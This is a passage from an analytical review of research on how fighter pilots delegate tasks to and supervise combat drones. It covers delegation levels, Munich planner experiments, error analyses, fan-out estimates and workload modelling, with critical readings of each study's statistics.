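| Level | The pilot decides | The software decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Direction, height and speed | How to hold them | "Minion 4, turn north and climb" |
| Task for one aircraft | The job and which aircraft does it | The route and how to do the job | "Minion 4, photograph this launcher" |
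| Task for the team | The job | Which aircraft do it, in what steps and when | "Find and destroy the launchers at these sites" |
| Shared goal | The purpose of the mission | Which jobs it requires, and everything above | "Keep this road open for our troops" |

Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, say a task has to specify a place, an action, a time, any constraints and the tactics. A constraint might be a required sensor or another task that has to come first. Tactics include whether to finish quickly or save fuel. The delegation level depends on how many of these five elements the pilot leaves to the software.

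A playbook lets a pilot quickly assign a task to a team of aircraft. As in American football, the plays are named and defined in advance, and calling one sets several aircraft moving. A pilot might touch a radar on the map and call a "suppress" play, which sends one CCA to jam the radar and another to attack it. The pilot can accept the play's standard settings or change some of them, for example by excluding Minion 2. FLEX-IT, a research interface that Heilemann and colleagues describe, offers every level of control from manual control of one vehicle up to plays. A play saves time only when its built-in assumptions fit the situation, and the pilot has to remember those assumptions.

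The pilot can't usefully give orders to individual drones in a swarm. A swarm may have ten or more simple drones that react to their neighbours, and in earlier research swarms performed worse when people intervened directly. In the German design, the pilot gives the whole swarm one task, and a program translates it into settings for the drones.

### Drone teams that organised themselves

Much of the research on delegation from a fighter cockpit comes from the Institute of Flight Systems at the German armed forces' university in Munich. Its researchers started with a high level of delegation. *Single-Seat Cockpit-Based Management of Multiple UCAVs* (Gangl, Lettl and Schulte, 2013) described a concept in which one fighter pilot manages several combat drones, and software on board the drones coordinates them.

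In the group's simulator, pilots completed all their missions with three such drones. But they sometimes had too little to do, and they asked to be able to assign specific jobs to individual drones, especially in quiet periods. According to Heilemann and colleagues, the high autonomy and complicated team behaviour reduced the pilots' situation awareness and control and led to complacency, meaning that people check an automated system less than they should. In another of the group's experiments, four drones pursued the mission goal on their own initiative as the pilot's partners, and the pilot found some of their combined behaviour hard to understand.

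These are brief summaries without figures, by a group that went on to promote a different design, though it was criticising its own earlier work. The pilots' complaint is also plausible, because a pilot who didn't make the plan has to infer it from what the drones do.

### How the Munich planner completes an order

The group's later design puts a single planner on the pilot's own aircraft, between the pilot and the drones. The pilot creates a task in three steps:

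1. Touch a target on the map, such as a missile launcher, a road or an area.
2. Choose an action from a menu that lists what suits that target. The software fills in some of the settings with values based on interviews with German fighter pilots, and the pilot can change them.
3. Place the task on a timeline that shows what every aircraft is due to do.

The third step is where the pilot chooses how much to hand over:

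- If the pilot gives the task to the team, the planner chooses the aircraft and the best place in its queue. It also breaks a team task down into jobs for several aircraft.
- If the pilot chooses the vehicle, the planner still finds the best place in that vehicle's queue.
- If the pilot chooses the place in the queue, for example between two existing tasks, the planner works out the timing.
- If the pilot fixes the exact start time, the planner has to fit everything else around it.

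A drone without the right sensor or weapon shows no free slot, so the pilot can't give it the job by mistake. The drone finds its own route at all four settings, even when the pilot fixes the exact time.

The planner is most useful when tasks depend on each other. Suppose Minion 2 is due to photograph a launcher at 10:10, and Minion 3 is due to attack it at 10:15, once the picture has confirmed the target. The pilot then tells Minion 2 to photograph a bridge first, which takes eight minutes. The launcher picture slips to 10:18, so Minion 3 would attack before the target was confirmed. The planner moves the attack to after 10:18 and shows the new plan. Without the planner, the pilot would have to notice the conflict and move the attack by hand.

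The planning software looks for a plan that takes little time and uses few resources. A pilot may prefer a slower plan for reasons the software doesn't account for, and can then assign a task to another aircraft or reschedule it.

### How much time the planner saved

Heilemann and colleagues tested the planner in a simulator with eight German Air Force aircrew, four from the Eurofighter and four from the Tornado. They describe all eight as pilots, though their list marks one as a weapon systems officer. Each flew four missions with three combat drones, two with the planner and two without. The crews had to scout and attack important targets, check the damage, and deal with missile sites that appeared without warning. Without the planner, the crews still gave the drones whole tasks, so the experiment compared two ways of scheduling tasks. It doesn't show how much easier either is than steering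 the drones.

Giving an order took 0.9 seconds less on average with the planner (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 1.62, p = .006). The difference was small compared with how much the times varied. If the times followed a bell curve, an order given with the planner would take less time than one given without it only about 58% of the time.

Before making this comparison, the researchers deleted every order that took over 20 seconds. Many more of the deleted orders were manual, so the deletion made manual planning look faster than it was. The slow manual orders mostly affected other tasks in the plan, as in the bridge example, so interruptions to the pilot are unlikely to explain them. When the researchers analyzed orders that affected other tasks separately, with a limit of 30 seconds, the planner had a much clearer advantage (p < .001). The 0.9 seconds therefore probably understates the average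 saving. Any average is also of limited use here, because the planner hardly changed the time taken by simple orders but prevented some very slow ones.

The p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. The main test appears to treat the 417 orders as independent evidence, but they came from only eight pilots, or about 52 orders each. If one pilot worked unusually well with the planner, all of that pilot's orders would shift the result in the same direction. Heilemann and colleagues don't report a fairer test, which would calculate each pilot's average saving and check whether those eight averages were reliably above zero.

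The saving was larger for jobs that needed several drones. Crews could set these up with one team task or with a separate task for each aircraft, and the team task was 9.5 seconds faster on average (p < .001). Crews used team tasks in 81% of these situations. But they chose the method themselves. They may have set separate tasks when the situation was unusual, or the people who preferred separate tasks may have been slower anyway. Making fewer entries must explain some of the 9.5 seconds, but finding out how much would take an experiment that assigned the method at random.

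### Planning errors and unwanted jobs

The crews made three planning errors without the planner and two with it. That is far too few to show that the planner prevents errors, although the paper's summary says it reduces the potential for them. Finding and correcting an error took about 180 seconds on average without the planner, in which time a jet flying at 480 knots covers 24 nautical miles, and about 20 seconds with it. These averages come from only five errors, but the difference is easy to explain, because the planner displayed a conflict as soon as the pilot created it, while in the manual version the pilot had to discover it.

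The planner assigned 105 tasks from the team orders. Three of the crew members later moved nine of them (8.6%) to another aircraft. In all nine cases, the planner had assigned the task to the pilot's own fighter, and the pilot didn't want to do it. A planner that treats the pilot's aircraft like any other member of the team may choose it because it is closest, without accounting for the attention the task will take away from commanding the others. A setting that stops the planner from assigning team tasks to the pilot's aircraft would probably have prevented all nine changes.

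The low number of changes doesn't prove that the other 96 assignments were good. The crews may have agreed with them, found them good enough, or not looked closely.

When crews ordered a job for a single drone, they most often chose the job's place in the queue themselves. Some did so almost every time, others preferred to choose only the vehicle, and one used the queue and team settings but never the vehicle setting. Heilemann and colleagues inferred that the crews were not overloaded, because overloaded crews would have let the planner choose. This inference is weak because a busy person may just as easily stick to a familiar method.

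### Missions with reliable drones and easy flying

Each of the same eight people also flew six full missions with the planner, against increasingly strong air defences. They could all manage the drones, and none felt overwhelmed. They trusted the drones and spent little time monitoring them.

The simulator made this easier than it would be in a real fighter. The autopilot flew the pilot's own aircraft more than 70% of the time, and software did much of the radar work. Heilemann and colleagues expected that commanding the drones would mostly be about as complex as doing it from a ground station. The Hornet pilots had to hold formation by hand, and their flying suffered. The German missions don't show whether the planner would have helped with that, though saving 9.5 seconds per order should reduce the time spent looking down.

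The researchers also built no failures into the planner or the drones, though they recommend doing so in future. Trusting a system and rarely checking it is efficient as long as the system works. Checking and correcting therefore took less effort in these missions than it would with software that sometimes fails. The institute was testing its own design, and Heilemann had a patent pending on a method for controlling several vehicles.

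In the hardest mission, handing over more may have left pilots less aware of the missile sites they faced. In one version, the pilots could assign each drone an area and let it attack any missile site it found there. In the other, the drones lacked this freedom, but the pilots had a swarm of decoys to provoke the enemy's radars. Average workload on the NASA-TLX was about 42 with the freer drones and 49 with the decoys. But in the debriefing, 75% of the pilots who had used the freer drones could not say how many missile sites there had been or of what type.

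The two versions differed in more than the drones' freedom. There is also no matching figure for the pilots with decoys, who may have forgotten just as much. A pilot doesn't need to remember every site that a drone has destroyed, but a pilot who never knew about a site can't notice that a drone has missed it.

### What went wrong for ten fighter pilots

A later version of the Munich system gave pilots more ways to command the drones. *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit* (Dudek, 2025), a doctoral thesis on assisted command of drones from a fighter, reports an experiment that recorded in detail how ten German fighter pilots used them. Each pilot commanded three drones in a mission to destroy two ballistic missile launchers and then support troops on the ground. Afterwards, the experimenter replayed the mission with the pilot, stopped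 at each use of the drone controls and asked what the pilot had intended.

The pilots used the controls correctly in 178 of the recorded cases and wrongly in 39. In another 22 cases they didn't use a function that would have helped.

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The pilot accepted an unsuitable default setting | 16 |
| The planner chose a different aircraft from the one the pilot wanted | 9 |
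| The pilot pressed the wrong button or made a gesture by accident | 7 |
| The pilot misunderstood what a function did | 5 |
| The pilot changed the plan but activated it too late | 2 |

All 16 cases in the top row happened because the default height for reconnaissance was above the clouds, where the drones couldn't take usable pictures. Some pilots noticed early, while others lost time. Having to enter a height for every task might have made pilots think of the clouds, but it would also have added an entry to each task.

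In five of the nine cases where the planner picked an unwanted aircraft, it picked the pilot's own, as in the earlier experiment. In some of the others, the pilot had a tactical reason to prefer a different drone. The planner mainly optimised for a short mission and ignored each aircraft's heading. A pilot who ordered an attack on a missile site expected the job to go to a drone already in range and heading towards the site.

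In 25 of the 39 cases, the problem was something the software had filled in, compared with seven slips of the hand. Delegation seems to have replaced some errors of entry with errors of assumption, which are harder to see because the pilot did nothing wrong when giving the order. Dudek counted repeated uses of the same function as one case, and the experimenter judged what was correct, so these counts are not an error rate. The experiment also had no version with less delegation for comparison.

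The pilots still wanted to move their drones directly. In 56 of the 178 correct cases, almost a third, they were positioning an aircraft, often by sending it to a point on the map. They did this to get a drone away from a threat, to have it close to the next job, or to make up for poor behaviour by the software. A cockpit that offered only team goals would take away this option.

In ten of the 22 cases where pilots didn't use a useful function, they hadn't thought of it. Most of these cases involved giving orders by voice or gaze, which the pilots had practised less. In two other cases, the pilot didn't want the software to choose the aircraft. Limited practice is a general problem with these experiments. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *MUM-T testing in the jet simulator "Pilot-in-the-Loop"* describes a campaign in which two pilots came each week, were briefed for about a day and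 a half, and then flew five full missions with other experiments in between. A squadron pilot would have months to learn which delegation level suits which situation.

Dudek suggests standing rules as one remedy. A pilot could set a normal working height for each drone before the mission. The software would then apply it to every task and warn the pilot when it didn't suit one. This would keep orders short without relying on a default that the pilot has never seen.

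### Choosing an aircraft under time pressure

Another of Dudek's experiments shows how an easy order can cause a problem later. Eight fighter pilots used three drones to stop enemy vehicles from crossing a river, and the vehicles appeared faster and faster. The pilots could order an attack and let the software pick a drone, or pick one themselves. Letting the software pick was usually quicker, and the software always found a drone with a suitable weapon. But it didn't spread the attacks evenly, so one drone could run out of a weapon that the pilot needed later. Pilots could ration the weapons by picking the drones themselves.

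The pilots gave these orders by touch, by voice, or by looking at a target and pressing a button on the stick or throttle. They stopped about the same share of targets with each method: 85.5% by touch, 84.8% by voice and 81.7% by gaze. The typical order took 8.9 seconds by touch, 9.1 by voice and 10.4 by gaze. Gaze could be the fastest method when objects on the map were well separated, but crowded symbols made it unreliable. When the pilots could choose freely, they used voice for 76% of their orders.

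Some missions also included a second task, either answering radio calls or pressing a button when a red triangle appeared. The pilots did worse on the radio calls when they gave orders by voice, and worse on the triangle task when they gave them by touch or gaze. This fits the separate-resources account of attention, and the participants were fighter pilots commanding several drones rather than students in a laboratory. But results from eight pilots aren't conclusive, and the pilots' own aircraft circled automatically throughout. A team order helps whether it is given by voice, touch or gaze, because the pilot doesn't have to name or select an individual aircraft.

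### Filling in the order or criticising it afterwards

Software can share the planning by proposing settings before the pilot starts, or by acting as a critic, which checks the settings the pilot has chosen and flags any problems. A critic should keep the pilot more involved, but the pilot has to do the work first.

Dudek compared the proposals and the critic in a test with the eight pilots from the river experiment. A new group of objects appeared on the map every 20 seconds. The pilot had to choose an attack direction and fuse type that would destroy every enemy object in the group without harming neutral ones. The display marked the expected damage. With proposals, the typical order took 6.3 seconds, and the pilots attacked 93.8% of the targets they could attack safely. With the critic, the typical order took 10.6 seconds, and the pilots attacked 89.4% and reported a higher workload.

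Leaving aside how faulty advice was handled, there were four wrong settings in 160 attacks using proposals and five using the critic. The critic took more time without measurably improving accuracy. Dudek suggests using proposals for frequent, minor decisions and criticism for rare, important ones. The experiment supports only the first half of this advice because it didn't test rare decisions.

Some pilots handed over more than the designers had intended. In eight cases they deliberately submitted bad settings so that the critic would flag them and offer its own solution, which they could then accept. Under time pressure, people may use a safety check to do their planning for them.

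The fastest orders give a rough idea of how long checking takes. When the standard settings were already right, a pilot using the critic could confirm them in as little as 1.1 seconds. With proposals, the fastest order took 2.2 seconds. Dudek thinks pilots took longer to examine a solution when the software had worked it out. If so, even a simple and correct proposal adds about a second of checking, but this estimate compares only the fastest orders, and the difference may have another cause.

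### An assistant for helicopter crews

Even a short order can take too long when a missile site appears next to the route. Heilemann and colleagues concluded that in critical moments the pilot may need software that helps plan without being told to.

The Munich group had already developed such assistants for military helicopter crews. In these crews the commander has to direct drones, point their sensors and interpret the pictures, which are jobs that a ground crew would otherwise do. Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, describe software that acts like an extra crew member. It works out what the crew is doing, what they will have to do next and how high their workload is, and then decides how far to step in. The group's rules for assistants are cautious:

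- Point the crew to the most urgent task.
- If the crew has too much to do, make the situation manageable again.
- Take over a task only if people can't do it, or if leaving it to them would be too risky or too costly.

The group reports that German helicopter pilots had a lower workload and performed better in its simulator trials. The pilots had both the assistant and the ability to give drones whole tasks, so the trials don't show how much each contributed. A helicopter crew also has two people, so the other pilot may notice if the software misjudges the commander's workload.

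German trials in the summer of 2018 tested task-level control in flight. An army test pilot commanded the mission from a helicopter and followed the drone's data on displays, while someone in a passenger seat operated the drone from a separate control station. The procedures were based on those that helicopters already use to fly in formation. The trials showed that crews could use task-level orders in flight, but as with the early Apache tests, an extra person did part of the work. The researchers also looked at shrinking the control station to a tablet, which would be a step towards doing without that person.

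### When the software steps in

The institute then tested three levels of help with eight German Air Force pilots in the fighter simulator. New missile sites threatened the route, a target, a drone or the pilot's own aircraft. At the lowest level, a message named the missing task and the pilot had to create it. At the middle level, the software proposed the task and the best drone for it, and the pilot could accept with one touch. At the highest level, the software gave the order itself, and the pilot could cancel it.

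Hints alone did little good, since the pilots had usually noticed the threats already. When a site threatened a drone or the pilot's own aircraft, the pilots rated their workload higher with a hint than without one, because they had to dismiss the message as well as create the task. Proposals and automatic orders had little or no effect on workload, although the researchers had expected them to lower it. The pilots made these ratings while watching a replay, and the ratings for missions without help were probably estimates, as in the Apache study.

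The pilots nevertheless liked the proposals and wanted more help when they were in danger themselves. When a missile site threatened their own aircraft, they evaded it first and dealt with the drones afterwards. Automatic orders were therefore most welcome in that situation, although the difference was not statistically significant. In less urgent situations, pilots criticised the software for taking over. An assistant that acts on its own only when the pilot's aircraft is under threat would suit both preferences. It could detect the threat from the jet's warning receiver, without estimating the pilot's workload.

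Less ambitious software can just tell people which drone to attend to next. In *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and Yang, 2019), 30 volunteers at a Korean university supervised six drones that needed short decisions before they left a target area. If each decision takes three seconds, and one drone has four seconds left while another has seven, a person can deal with both only by starting with the more urgent one. The software recommended an order based on the drones' remaining time and the person's usual speed and gaze. With these recommendations and some colour changes to the display, the share of correct decisions rose from 88.4% to 90.4%. The gain is small, the volunteers weren't flying an aircraft themselves, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the colours. But the software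 left every decision to the person, so it could help without hiding the plan.

### Effort saved and effort added

A higher delegation level makes the order easier to give but adds work afterwards, because the pilot has to review a plan they didn't make and change anything unacceptable.

By a rough calculation, checking and correcting tasks can quickly use up the time a team order saves. Assume that the order creates four tasks and that moving a task takes ten seconds. With a team order that takes 9.5 seconds less than four separate orders, the pilot has 9.5 seconds for checks and corrections. If the pilot has to move 8.6% of the tasks, as in the Munich experiment, that is 4 × 0.086 = 0.34 tasks per order. Corrections then take about 3.4 seconds on average, which leaves 6.1 seconds, or about 1.5 seconds to check each task before the team order takes longer overall than the four separate ones.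 If the planner made twice as many unsuitable choices, the pilot would have only about 0.7 seconds per task.

But a pilot has less time to spare at some points in a mission than at others. A pilot evading a missile may have time to say "suppress that radar" but not to choose an aircraft, a route and a height. If the checking can wait until the danger has passed, the team order is worth giving even if it takes more time in total. The benefit is smaller when the checking can't wait, for example because a drone is about to fire.

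Larger orders are also harder to check. A pilot can check "Minion 4, photograph this launcher" against one line on the map. To judge a plan for four aircraft, the pilot has to know what each can do, which tasks depend on others and what assumptions the plan relies on, such as those about cloud cover. The Munich planner helps by showing conflicts immediately and letting the pilot change a single task without rebuilding the plan. It can't flag an assumption that nobody programmed it to check, such as one about whether the pilot wants to carry out the attack personally.

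The evidence favours letting pilots choose how much to delegate with each order. The pilots in Munich readily used team orders for complicated jobs, took back the tasks they didn't want, and still sent single drones to particular places. Pilots of the self-organising drone teams had asked for that ability. The drawback is a more complicated interface, which takes longer to learn and may lead a busy pilot to overlook the most suitable option.

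## How many aircraft one pilot can supervise

Pilots who delegate more with each order should be able to supervise more aircraft. The proposed ratios for CCAs range from two to eight per fighter, but none is based on measurements of pilots. Researchers have tried to estimate a limit with a formula, simulations of the pilot's tasks, and experiments. Most of this work assumes or tests a supervisor who is not also flying an aircraft.

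### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is an estimate of how many vehicles one person can supervise. It depends on three times:

- Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle does its job acceptably without attention.
- Interaction time (IT) is how long the person takes to understand the vehicle's problem, decide what to do and give the order.
- Waiting time (WT) is how long a vehicle that needs attention goes without it.

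In an invented example, a pilot can leave each CCA alone for 60 seconds and then needs 12 seconds to give it a new order. After dealing with one CCA, the pilot has 60 seconds before it needs attention again, which is enough to deal with 60/12 = 5 others. Counting the first one, that makes six:

Fan-out = NT/IT + 1 = 60/12 + 1 = 6

In practice, the pilot won't always respond at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, treat a wait as if it made the interaction longer, because the vehicle performs badly the whole time. If each CCA waits 8 seconds on average, the number falls to four:

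Fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1 = 60/(12 + 8) + 1 = 4

Both calculations assume the person does nothing but supervise. If flying and fighting leave the pilot 40% of the time for the CCAs, simple scaling gives 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 aircraft. Stretching the 20 seconds to 20/0.4 = 50 seconds instead gives 60/50 + 1 = 2.2. The second answer is higher only because it lets each CCA perform badly for 50 seconds at a time instead of 20. These are rough estimates, not predictions, but they suggest that someone who could supervise four CCAs from a desk might manage only one or two from a cockpit.

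### How researchers tested it

The formula comes from research on ground robots. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood originally divided a robot's activity time by the interaction time. Activity time is how long the robot makes progress after an order, including during the interaction itself. If the robot keeps working throughout the interaction, activity time is NT + IT, and dividing by IT gives NT/IT + 1. If it stops during the interaction, the result is NT/IT. In that case, the pilot in the first example would be responsible for six CCAs, with five working at any moment.

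Olsen and Wood tested the idea by having people send simulated robots through mazes to find ten targets. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured how many were moving on average. All the robots had the same controls, but some were better at getting around obstacles.

| Robot | Average number moving, many obstacles | Average number moving, fewer obstacles |
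|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The same controls therefore produced fan-outs from 1.5 to 9.1, depending on the robot and the maze. When the robots that bounced off obstacles moved five times as fast, their fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6 because they got into trouble sooner. The estimated effort per robot rose by 25 to 46% when people had to scroll around the maze on a smaller screen.

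Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by letting a robot run alone until it reached its goal or got stuck. The measured times were too long, because people gave a robot short, safe goals and stepped in before it got stuck. A manufacturer that times how long a CCA can carry out a task unaided would probably overestimate neglect time in the same way, since a pilot may not be willing to leave the aircraft alone for that long.

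Cummings and Mitchell studied how long drones wait for a person's attention, using 12 people, most of them military officers or cadets, who supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Including the waits lowered the calculated limit on how many drones one person could supervise by between 36% and 67%, depending on how the software helped. Some drones waited because the person was busy with another one, but most of the waiting happened because the person hadn't noticed that a drone needed anything. Quicker controls would not recover this unnoticed time, which made up 63% of all waiting in the easier missions and 72% in the harder ones.

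The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed whenever a drone needed attention and the person was doing nothing, so they may have included some time people spent thinking. Only three people used each version of the software, so comparisons between versions are weak. Still, one result fits the earlier evidence on fixation. One version predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes to avoid them, and its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. The smallest reduction, 36%, came with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds.

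Every participant supervised four drones, so the experiment did not test whether people could handle the number the formula gives. Cummings and Mitchell describe that number as an upper limit given what people and systems can do, not as a forecast.

### Why combat breaks the assumptions

The formula works with averages, so it treats demands as if they arrived evenly. Suppose each of four CCAs needs a 12-second order every 80 seconds. If the requests come 20 seconds apart, the pilot can answer each one immediately. But if a missile site switches on its radar and all four CCAs need new orders at once, the second waits 12 seconds, the third 24 and the fourth 36. A jet flying at 480 knots covers almost five nautical miles in 36 seconds. In both cases the pilot spends 48 of the 80 seconds giving orders, so the average workload is the same.

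The pilot is also likely to face an emergency at the same time, since the missile site may threaten the fighter too. In the Munich simulator, pilots under threat evaded first and dealt with their drones afterwards. The share of the pilot's time left for the CCAs could therefore drop from 40% to almost nothing when they need the most attention.

At the calculated limit of six CCAs, each needing 12 seconds of the pilot's time in every 72, the pilot has no spare time even if the demands are evenly spaced. Cummings and Mitchell cite research in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping to 70% would lower the limit to about four aircraft, before allowing for any waiting or flying.

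The three times also change with the number of aircraft. More aircraft mean longer queues, so a waiting time measured with four CCAs will underestimate the wait with eight. Olsen and Wood expected interaction time to grow too, because the operator has more vehicles to check and has to remember what each one was doing.

The formula also assumes that the vehicles are identical and independent. CCAs may carry different equipment, and if one has to photograph a target before another attacks it, a late order to the first delays both. The formula can then overestimate how many aircraft a pilot can supervise. It can also underestimate the number, because one team order can direct several CCAs. The number of separate decisions a pilot faces may therefore be a better guide to the limit than the number of aircraft.

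### Adding up a pilot's tasks

IMPRINT, the Army's workload forecasting software, can represent uneven demands because it simulates a mission moment by moment. Andrews (2020), in *Human Performance Modeling*, a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, used it to model a fighter pilot with three drones against four enemy aircraft. The method has three steps:

1. List the pilot's tasks, how long each takes and what can follow it.
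2. Score how much each task demands of seven resources: sight, hearing, thought, speech, touch, fine hand movements and larger body movements.
3. Simulate the mission many times, drawing the durations and outcomes at random, and add up the scores of all the tasks under way at each moment.

For example, watching a drone carry out a steering order scores 11.8, made up of 6.8 for thought and 5.0 for sight. Receiving a radio message scores 6.6. If the message arrives while the pilot is watching the drone, the two tasks add 18.4 to the score for the pilot's own flying. Andrews treated a total above 60 as overload.

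The model's durations and probabilities came from videos of nine former military pilots, each flying four such fights in a simulator. In the model, the drones raised the pilot's average workload from 33.8 to 42.3. The pilot and drones together shot down all four enemy aircraft in 18.4% of the simulated fights, while a pilot without drones never did. In a sample run with drones, workload reached 61 when a radio message arrived during an attack, compared with a peak of 47 in the run without drones. The average of 42.3 does not show that overload, which is a good reason to simulate the mission instead of relying on a formula.

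Andrews then varied how much the pilot handed over in each order.

| What the pilot does | Seconds to give an order | Average workload | Enemy aircraft left, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights without drones | None | 33.8 | 3.8 |
| Steers each drone | 40 | 43.2 | 2.5 |
| Gives general orders, such as "intercept" | 10 | 42.7 | 1.8 |
| Orders an attack and leaves the method to the drones | 5 | 42.2 | 1.4 |
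| Mixes these orders but stays out of the fight | Varies | 19.8 | 1.9 |

Giving the drones more control greatly improved the mission results but lowered average workload by only one point. The small drop depends heavily on a scoring assumption Andrews made in the model, that watching a drone carry out an attack by itself demands almost as much (10.8) as watching one follow a steering order (11.8). If pilots give much less attention to the more capable drone, their workload would fall further, though they might also notice less. The better mission results depend on the assumption that the software fights nearly as well by itself as it would under a pilot's direction.

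Andrews recommended drones that can take all three kinds of order, partly because workload averaged only 19.8 in the last row. But that version also kept the pilot's own aircraft out of the fight. In the original model, where the pilot mixed the three kinds of order and did fight, workload averaged 42.3. Almost all of the drop to 19.8 therefore seems to come from not fighting.

### Whether people have confirmed the model

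Andrews compared the model with the 36 fights that the nine pilots flew. It matched the distribution of surviving drones to within about 1 percentage point on average, and that of surviving enemy aircraft to within about 6. The model's fights lasted 9.4 minutes on average, and the pilots' lasted 8.6. However, Andrews had taken the model's durations and probabilities from those same 36 fights, so a reasonable match was likely. A stronger test would compare the model with fights not used to build it.

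Nobody has confirmed the workload predictions. The pilots rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, but they all flew under one set of conditions and never flew the versions without drones or with only one kind of order. Andrews therefore couldn't check whether their ratings rose and fell as the model predicted.

*Reshaping Airpower* (Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues, 2020), a shorter account of the work, notes that the model omits routine scans of the instruments and airspace, as well as the strain of hard manoeuvres. Including these would probably have raised the predicted workload. The model always has three drones, and Andrews and colleagues left the question of how many one pilot can handle to future research.

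### The Munich gaze test

In the 2025 Munich test, Shillig and colleagues gradually increased the number of drones from one to seven. Five military helicopter pilots, with an average of 2,265 flight hours, sat in an attack helicopter simulator but didn't have to fly. They read instructions on a side screen and gave the drones tasks on a map. Occasionally, an instruction told them to look at a particular drone. The researchers replayed the eye-tracking recording at a tenth of normal speed and timed how long the pilot's gaze took to move from the instruction to the drone.

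| Drones | Number of timings | Median time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 s | 0.66 s |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 s | 0.23 s |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 s | 0.40 s |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 s | 0.71 s |

Shillig and colleagues expected that pilots could keep track of five to seven drones. Because the pilots were slower with three drones than with two, they concluded that the real capacity is considerably lower. The data don't support a limit of two, because the difference between two and three drones could easily be chance (p = .17) and the median time with four drones was almost back to where it started. None of the other differences was significant either.

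The researchers argue that a few very slow responses with two drones came from too little training, and that the slowdown at three drones would be statistically significant without those responses. They may be right about the training. But the number of drones increased during the session, so the pilots had the least practice when they had the fewest drones, and the test can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of adding drones. Excluding the slow responses after seeing the results would also make a significant difference easier to find.

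The standard deviation of the times was 0.66 seconds with two drones, 0.23 with three and 0.71 with seven, so it did not rise steadily as drones were added, although Shillig and colleagues also point to a growing spread.

The test also doesn't show that extra drones are harmless. It included only six or seven timings for some numbers of drones, so it could have missed a real effect. And finding a drone on a map is a small part of supervising it. A delay of a third of a second hardly matters if giving the order takes ten seconds, and a pilot could find all seven drones instantly but still have no time to decide what they should do.

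When the pilots were unsure, they often looked first at the wrong drone, frequently one they had dealt with recently, before looking at the right one. The same confusion could lead a busy pilot to give an order to the wrong CCA.

To find a limit, researchers would have to give pilots the same mission with one aircraft, then two, then three, until the results stopped improving. Olsen and Wood call this point the fan-out plateau. They didn't look for it because that would have taken too many runs, even though their participants only had to steer robots through a maze. The 2003 experiment with student pilots tested no more than two drones. An experiment with CCAs would also have to measure how well the pilots flew and fought, since they might keep the extra aircraft busy by neglecting their own.

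### One person and 76 delivery drones

Commercial operators already plan for much larger numbers. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested six pilots who supervise drones for the delivery company Wing. The pilots used Wing's simulator for two one-hour sessions, the first with about 30 drones in the air and the second with about 76. In each session, crewed aircraft came near the drones and the weather worsened.

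The researchers estimated workload from sensors that monitored the pilots' hearts, eyes, voices and arm muscles. Workload averaged about 29 in both sessions, on a scale where 60 or more means overload. The pilots also rated their own workload as low, and they answered more than 92% of questions about the situation correctly. Adams and colleagues wrote that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that having more drones harms performance.

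The results are good evidence that this particular job doesn't get much harder with more drones. But all six pilots had the larger fleet second, when they knew what to expect, so practice could have hidden some increase in difficulty.

The study also tested IMPRINT against people. The standard software adds the same workload for every extra drone. Adams and colleagues thought this unrealistic for drones that fly themselves, so they used a formula in which each extra drone adds less than the one before:

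w = a × (1 + 0.5 × ln n)

Here w is the workload of monitoring n drones, a is the workload of monitoring one, and ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 30 drones to 76 raises the part in brackets from 2.7 to 3.2, about 17%, while the standard method would raise the workload by about 150%. Even with this slower growth, the software predicted an overall workload of 77.8 with the smaller fleets and 91.8 with the larger one. Both are well into overload and around three times what the sensors indicated.

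The sensors may have read too low, but the pilots' ratings match the readings. Adams and colleagues blame the limits of the software and the lack of good workload models for this kind of job. Their result is a reason to distrust untested IMPRINT predictions, including those for fighter pilots. It doesn't show that Andrews's figures are too high, because Andrews's model leaves out some of the hardest parts of a fighter pilot's job.

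The delivery pilots could handle so many drones because they made very few decisions about any one of them. Software assigned and flew the deliveries. The pilots could do little except pause new departures or order drones to land, and the study left out the landing orders. Each pause applied to the whole fleet. The pilots spent 71% of their display-viewing time on the display that showed crewed aircraft and 24% on the one that showed the drones. In the fan-out formula, the interaction time per drone is close to zero, so the number of drones can be very large.

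Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a study in which one person supervised 100 ground and air robots in urban areas, as part of a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA. Unlike that person, a CCA pilot also has to fly a fighter, and may have to make a separate decision for each aircraft while an enemy tries to make several of them fail at once.

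Even in the routine delivery job, pilots could be slow to notice a problem. The new weather report should have led them to pause departures, but in the first session four of the six still had not done so about two minutes after it appeared. The delivery drones could carry on safely in the simulator during that time, but a CCA heading towards a missile site might be shot down.

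## Handing over the flying of the pilot's own aircraft

The delivery pilots could supervise 76 drones partly because they had no aircraft of their own to fly. A fighter pilot will always have one, but software can do some of the flying. In the earlier fan-out example, a pilot with 40% of their time to spare could supervise 1.6 CCAs. If automating the pilot's own aircraft raised that share to 70%, the same rough calculation would give 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 CCAs. The real gain depends on how much attention the pilot spends watching the automation.

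| What flies the own aircraft | Work that disappears | Monitoring that appears |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot, with better flight controls | Constant small corrections to speed, height and heading | Which of these the controls are holding |
| An autopilot that follows a route | Steering from point to point | Whether the route is still safe and the aircraft is still on it |
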